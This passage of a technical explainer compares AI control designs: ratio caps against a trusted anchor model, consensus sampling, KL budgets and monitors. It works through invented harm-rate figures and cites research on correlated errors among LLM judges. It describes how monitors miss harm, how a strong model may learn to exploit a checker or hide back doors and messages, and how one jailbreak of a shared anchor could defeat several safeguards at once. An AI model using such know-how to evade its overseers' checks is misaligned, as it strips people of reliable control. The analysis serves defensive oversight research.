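It is more useful to measure how often the checker is right on the task itself, first alone and then with the evidence, instructions and critic it will have in deployment. Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar audit before anyone relies on debate. The audit requires answers already known to be right or wrong, which are easy to get for programming problems but hard to get for the open-ended work where developers most need oversight. Developers also have to repeat it for each new strong model and during training, because a checker that passes at the start may be much less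 accurate once the model has learned to exploit it.

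## The designs compared on one task

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers a million requests a day. Its strong model gives a seriously harmful answer to one request in a thousand, or 1,000 a day. The company also has a small trusted model, the anchor, that would give such an answer to only one request in a million. These figures are invented, but they let us compare the designs by the number of harmful answers a day.

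### What each design promises

A ratio cap of 10 on complete answers limits the assistant's rate of harmful answers to ten times the anchor's. The assistant would give at most one harmful answer in 100,000, or ten a day, even if the strong model attempted harm every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has the same limit.

Conformal Policy Control would have trouble certifying that figure from data. It would need a record of about a million anchor answers, none of them harmful, and an anchor that causes harm once in a million answers has only a 37% chance of producing such a record.

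In the worst case, a KL budget of 10 nats allows harm in 76% of answers, far above the strong model's existing rate. To guarantee a harm rate of at most one in 100,000, the budget would have to be about 0.000014 nats, which would leave the assistant almost identical to the anchor. Even guaranteeing one in 1,000 would require a budget of about 0.006 nats. The actual harm rate under a 10-nat budget could be much lower than this worst case, as copying was in the tests of Anchored Decoding, but the company would have to measure it.

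A KL penalty alone does not set a numerical bound on how often the strong model gives harmful answers. Its rate of one in a thousand may already be the result of training with such a penalty, and that rate depends on how badly the reward model overrates harmful answers.

A monitor with 90% recall misses 100 of the 1,000 harmful answers, or one in every 10,000 answers overall. That rate is ten times the limit under the cap, and it is an estimate that holds only while recall stays at 90%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor also flags about 1,000 harmless answers a day.

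The company needs to know the anchor's harm rate to use the cap, and the strong model's to use the monitor. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how little evidence a clean test record provides about such rates. A run of 520 tests without a harmful output is only 1.3 times as likely at a true rate of one in 2,000 as at one in 1,000. Getting even this weak evidence on whether the anchor's rate is one in a million or one in two million would take about 520,000 clean tests. If someone can recognize the strong model's harmful answers, its rate is easier to estimate because those answers are more common.

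### A more capable model

The company now replaces the strong model with a more capable one. The new model is also harmful one time in a thousand, but its overlap with the anchor is 0.001 instead of 0.2.

Consensus sampling with two models, one of them assumed safe, returns an answer only when both models give it enough probability. The table shows the effect of the lower overlap, assuming for simplicity that the overlap is the same on every request.

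| Overlap | Rounds R | Requests with no answer | Most harmful answers per million requests | Most harmful answers per million answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 11% | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 99% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 37% | 632 | 1,000 |

With ten rounds, the assistant now declines 99% of requests. With 1,000 rounds, it declines 37%, but the general limit on risk rises from 10 harmful answers per million requests to 1,000, which is no better than the strong model's rate without a safeguard. The limits in the table are slightly tighter because their calculation includes the overlap.

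The last column shows that at an overlap of 0.001, up to one in a thousand of the answers users receive could be harmful, whether the system runs ten rounds or a thousand. Ten rounds look safe because the assistant hardly ever answers with so few rounds.

Kalai and colleagues suggest reducing abstention faster by multiplying the chance of accepting each draw by 2ᴸ, up to a maximum of 1. With L = 7 and ten rounds, abstention could fall to about 25%, but the limit on risk becomes 1,280 times the safer model's rate. They argue that a malicious model without information about the other models' probabilities may do much less harm than this limit allows. That may be true, but a developer who relies on this argument no longer has a useful guarantee.

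A ratio cap has the same problem. If the overlap is 0.001, the answers that the strong model is more likely than the anchor to give make up at least 99.9% of the strong model's output and at most 0.1% of the anchor's. Under a cap of 10, the assistant can give those answers at most 1% of the time. The rest of the time, it must decline or give an answer that the anchor is at least as likely as the strong model to give. If the overlap is 0.2, the same calculation doesn't limit how often the assistant can give the answers the strong model is more likely to give.

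Low overlap can reflect differences in style rather than ability. Two models that differ only in punctuation habits can diverge slightly at every sentence, and those differences multiply over a long answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a good model may adapt to the conventions of the text so far, which would slow the loss of overlap. A developer might therefore recover some usefulness by training the two models to write in the same style, without making the anchor more capable.

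Overlap doesn't affect the monitor. It still passes every answer it doesn't flag, so the company gets nearly all the benefit of the new model. But if the new model's harmful answers are harder to recognize and recall falls to 50%, the monitor misses 500 a day instead of 100. True alarms also fall from 900 to 500, which could look like an improvement in the model's behavior.

A weak monitor may also reject good work that it doesn't understand. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used language models to grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer was different. The effect on a monitor should be smaller where a wrong answer can be harmless, but it could be large for medical advice or security code, where a mistake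 may be harmful.

### The cost to exceptional answers

The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* explains why limits based on probability rule out so much useful work. A model that imitates a good person is very unlikely either to take over the world or to solve open problems in quantum chemistry. Because both outcomes are rare under the trusted distribution, a limit that allows one also allows the other.

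Suppose a mathematician asks the assistant for a long proof, and the anchor would write a correct one, in any wording, once in a billion attempts. Suppose the anchor, when asked for code, would also write a program with a well-hidden back door once in a billion attempts. Under a cap of 10, the assistant can produce each of them at most once in 100 million attempts. The cap would have to be 500 million for the assistant to give the proof half the time. The back door could then also appear half the time, and the cap would no longer limit a harm that the anchor causes once in a million attempts.

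The anchor's probability can't distinguish the two because it measures only how surprising they are. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation as inherent in their method, since a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. They give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST approved and that later turned out to contain a back door planted by the National Security Agency.

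A program can check whether a proof is valid, so Kalai and colleagues suggest using the anchor's distribution over *valid* proofs as the reference, instead of its distribution over all texts. The one-in-a-billion factor then drops out, because every text under comparison is already a valid proof. The company would then need to know how often the anchor's valid proofs would be harmful, for example by carrying a hidden message. It can't measure this by sampling from the anchor, since it would need about a billion attempts for each valid proof, so it would have to argue that the anchor is too weak to hide anything. Business plans and medical recommendations usually have no equivalent of a proof checker.

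Making the anchor more capable would also help, but it could make it less trustworthy. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting the trusted model to write as an extremely capable person. That should produce better answers, but the model might imitate a biologist whose invention has terrible side effects, or a deceptive AI posing as an expert. One reader replied that this statistical trade-off is probably less important than whether the trusted distribution was safe in the first place.

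An anchor can also limit the strong model's performance by assigning high probability to wrong answers. In a toy experiment in *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, a model trained to predict a number sequence served as the anchor for one trained to earn a reward. The anchor's predictions were useless for earning the reward, and the combined model's best possible score stayed well below the maximum. An untrained network spreads its probability over many answers, including the good ones, and with one as the anchor, the best possible score approached the maximum. The trained anchor did better under the tightest KL limits.

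A reader of that post proposed letting the strong model choose only among the actions that make up the most likely 98% of the anchor's behavior. For a choice among a few actions, this would completely rule out a one-in-a-million harmful action, along with any equally rare good one. The rule's effect on long texts is less clear, because almost every individual text is extremely unlikely.

### What has to be true for each design

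The designs also differ in what happens when their assumptions fail. Some failures interrupt the service, while others go unnoticed unless someone checks the answers independently.

| Design | What the anchor supplies | What is promised | What must be true | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap | Its probability for each complete answer | Harm at most B times the anchor's rate | The anchor rarely causes harm on the same requests | Too large a gap shows as rejected answers; a worse anchor than expected gives no sign |
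| Consensus sampling | Its probability, as one of several models | Harm at most R times the average rate of the s safest models | At least s models are safe, and the models overlap | Abstentions; harm that the safe models share gives no sign |
| Domain filter | Its probability for the answer without the prompt | A limit on each single answer, for every prompt | Forbidden text is unlikely under the guide, and limiting one wording at a time is enough | Rejected good answers; false claims on the permitted subject pass unnoticed |
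| KL budget | Its probabilities for each next token | A limit on the average log likelihood ratio | Harm takes many steps that the anchor finds unlikely | Clumsy or false text if the budget is tight; short harmful outputs pass unnoticed |
| KL penalty | A starting point for training | No fixed limit | Reward errors are small compared with the penalty | Proxy reward rises while real quality falls |
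| Pessimistic imitation | The lowest plausible probability that people would act this way | A limit relative to the people themselves | A correct model of the people is among the candidates | Frequent requests for help; a missing correct model gives no sign |
| Monitor | A verdict on each answer | An estimate of the harm that gets through | Recall holds for this strong model | Often no sign, or fewer alarms |

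A company that sees its assistant declining 99% of requests will look for the cause the same day, but it may not learn that a monitor's recall has fallen until a harmful answer causes damage. Visible failure is also dangerous, because a company under commercial pressure may respond by loosening the limit.

### Putting designs together

The company could apply a ratio cap of 10 and then send every remaining answer to the monitor. If the monitor still catches 90% of the harm, at most one harmful answer a day gets through instead of ten. But the harm most likely to pass the cap is the kind the anchor tends to produce. If the anchor also serves as the monitor, it may miss that harm. The guaranteed limit therefore stays at ten a day.

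The company could instead use the monitor only where consensus sampling abstains, releasing the strong model's answer if the monitor passes it. At an overlap of 0.2 with ten rounds, consensus sampling adds at most 4.5 harmful answers a day. It abstains on about 107,000 requests, which go to the strong model. The strong model answers 107 of these harmfully, and the monitor misses about 11 of those answers. The total is about 15 harmful answers a day, compared with 100 for the monitor alone, and nearly every request gets an answer. This estimate assumes that harm is no more common among the requests on which the models disagree, which is optimistic. At an overlap of 0.001, nearly all requests go to the strong model and the total rises to about 109, so the combination is no better than the monitor alone.

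A second monitor would be simpler to add. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. If they miss harm at rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

The table applies this to two monitors that each miss 10% of the strong model's 1,000 harmful answers a day.

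| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss | Harmful answers that get through each day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 33 |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 42 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

The two middle values come from an experiment by Gorbett and colleagues with 15 open models that judged whether statements were true. The researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activations. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. In their data, choosing different families made little difference to shared mistakes. Pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false statements, and pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. In the example with a correlation of 0.36, raising one monitor's recall to 95% would cut the harmful answers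 that get through from 42 a day to 29, a larger improvement than switching families.

### Why models share mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how far two models' answers agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance, counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 others, and they gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

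Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in the same group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in two collections of test results, covering 349 and 71 models. In the smaller collection, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random.

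These results are most worrying for a developer who uses one frontier model to monitor another. They are less informative about a weak anchor, because Goel and colleagues measured the trend among models of similar accuracy. A weak model may make more mistakes than a strong one but share fewer of them with it. The studies also tested models on exam questions, and failures to notice sabotage could follow a different pattern.

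Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. With an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

This figure could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many similar judges the panel had. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while a majority of independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models, whose majority scored 84.3% while the best single model scored 90.5%.

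In that legal test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote discards a correct answer when only a minority of models give it. A monitoring system can instead raise an alarm whenever any monitor flags an answer, as the calculation for two monitors assumed. With this rule, two monitors that each flag 0.1% of harmless answers would together raise nearly 2,000 false alarms a day.

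Another common arrangement sends only doubtful cases to a stronger check, such as a person. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that if the first check's scores are accurate probabilities, the best rule has two thresholds. The system accepts answers that score above the higher threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to the stronger check. Harmful answers that the first check confidently accepts therefore never reach the stronger one. Using a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge, and that chaining the two brought only small gains.

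### Finding and avoiding shared errors

Agreement between monitors is weak evidence that they are right. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that averaging does not remove an error shared by every judge, and that the error cannot be detected from their scores or disagreements. Detecting it requires an outside source of truth or an extra assumption.

Gorbett and colleagues use logic as the extra assumption. They ask two models about a statement and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, and a developer can see this without knowing the right answer. In the worst case they report, 37% of the statements two models jointly accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were. The check can't detect a shared error when both models consistently accept the false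 statement and reject the true one. A developer could use it as a quick test of a proposed pair of monitors before collecting labeled examples.

Combinations of safety methods have the same problem. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide. They compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that many of their weaknesses overlap. They recommend favoring techniques that fail in different circumstances, sometimes even over more reliable ones.

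By that standard, a ratio cap and a monitor are a better pair than two monitors, because each can stop harm that the other lets through, as the hidden back door and crude abuse examples showed. They still share some weaknesses. If both use the same anchor, a prompt that gets the anchor to comply may defeat both. Dung and Mai also list unwillingness to accept the drawbacks of safety measures as a weakness common to many techniques. A company that loosens its cap because the assistant declines too many requests may also raise the threshold of a monitor that flags too many answers.
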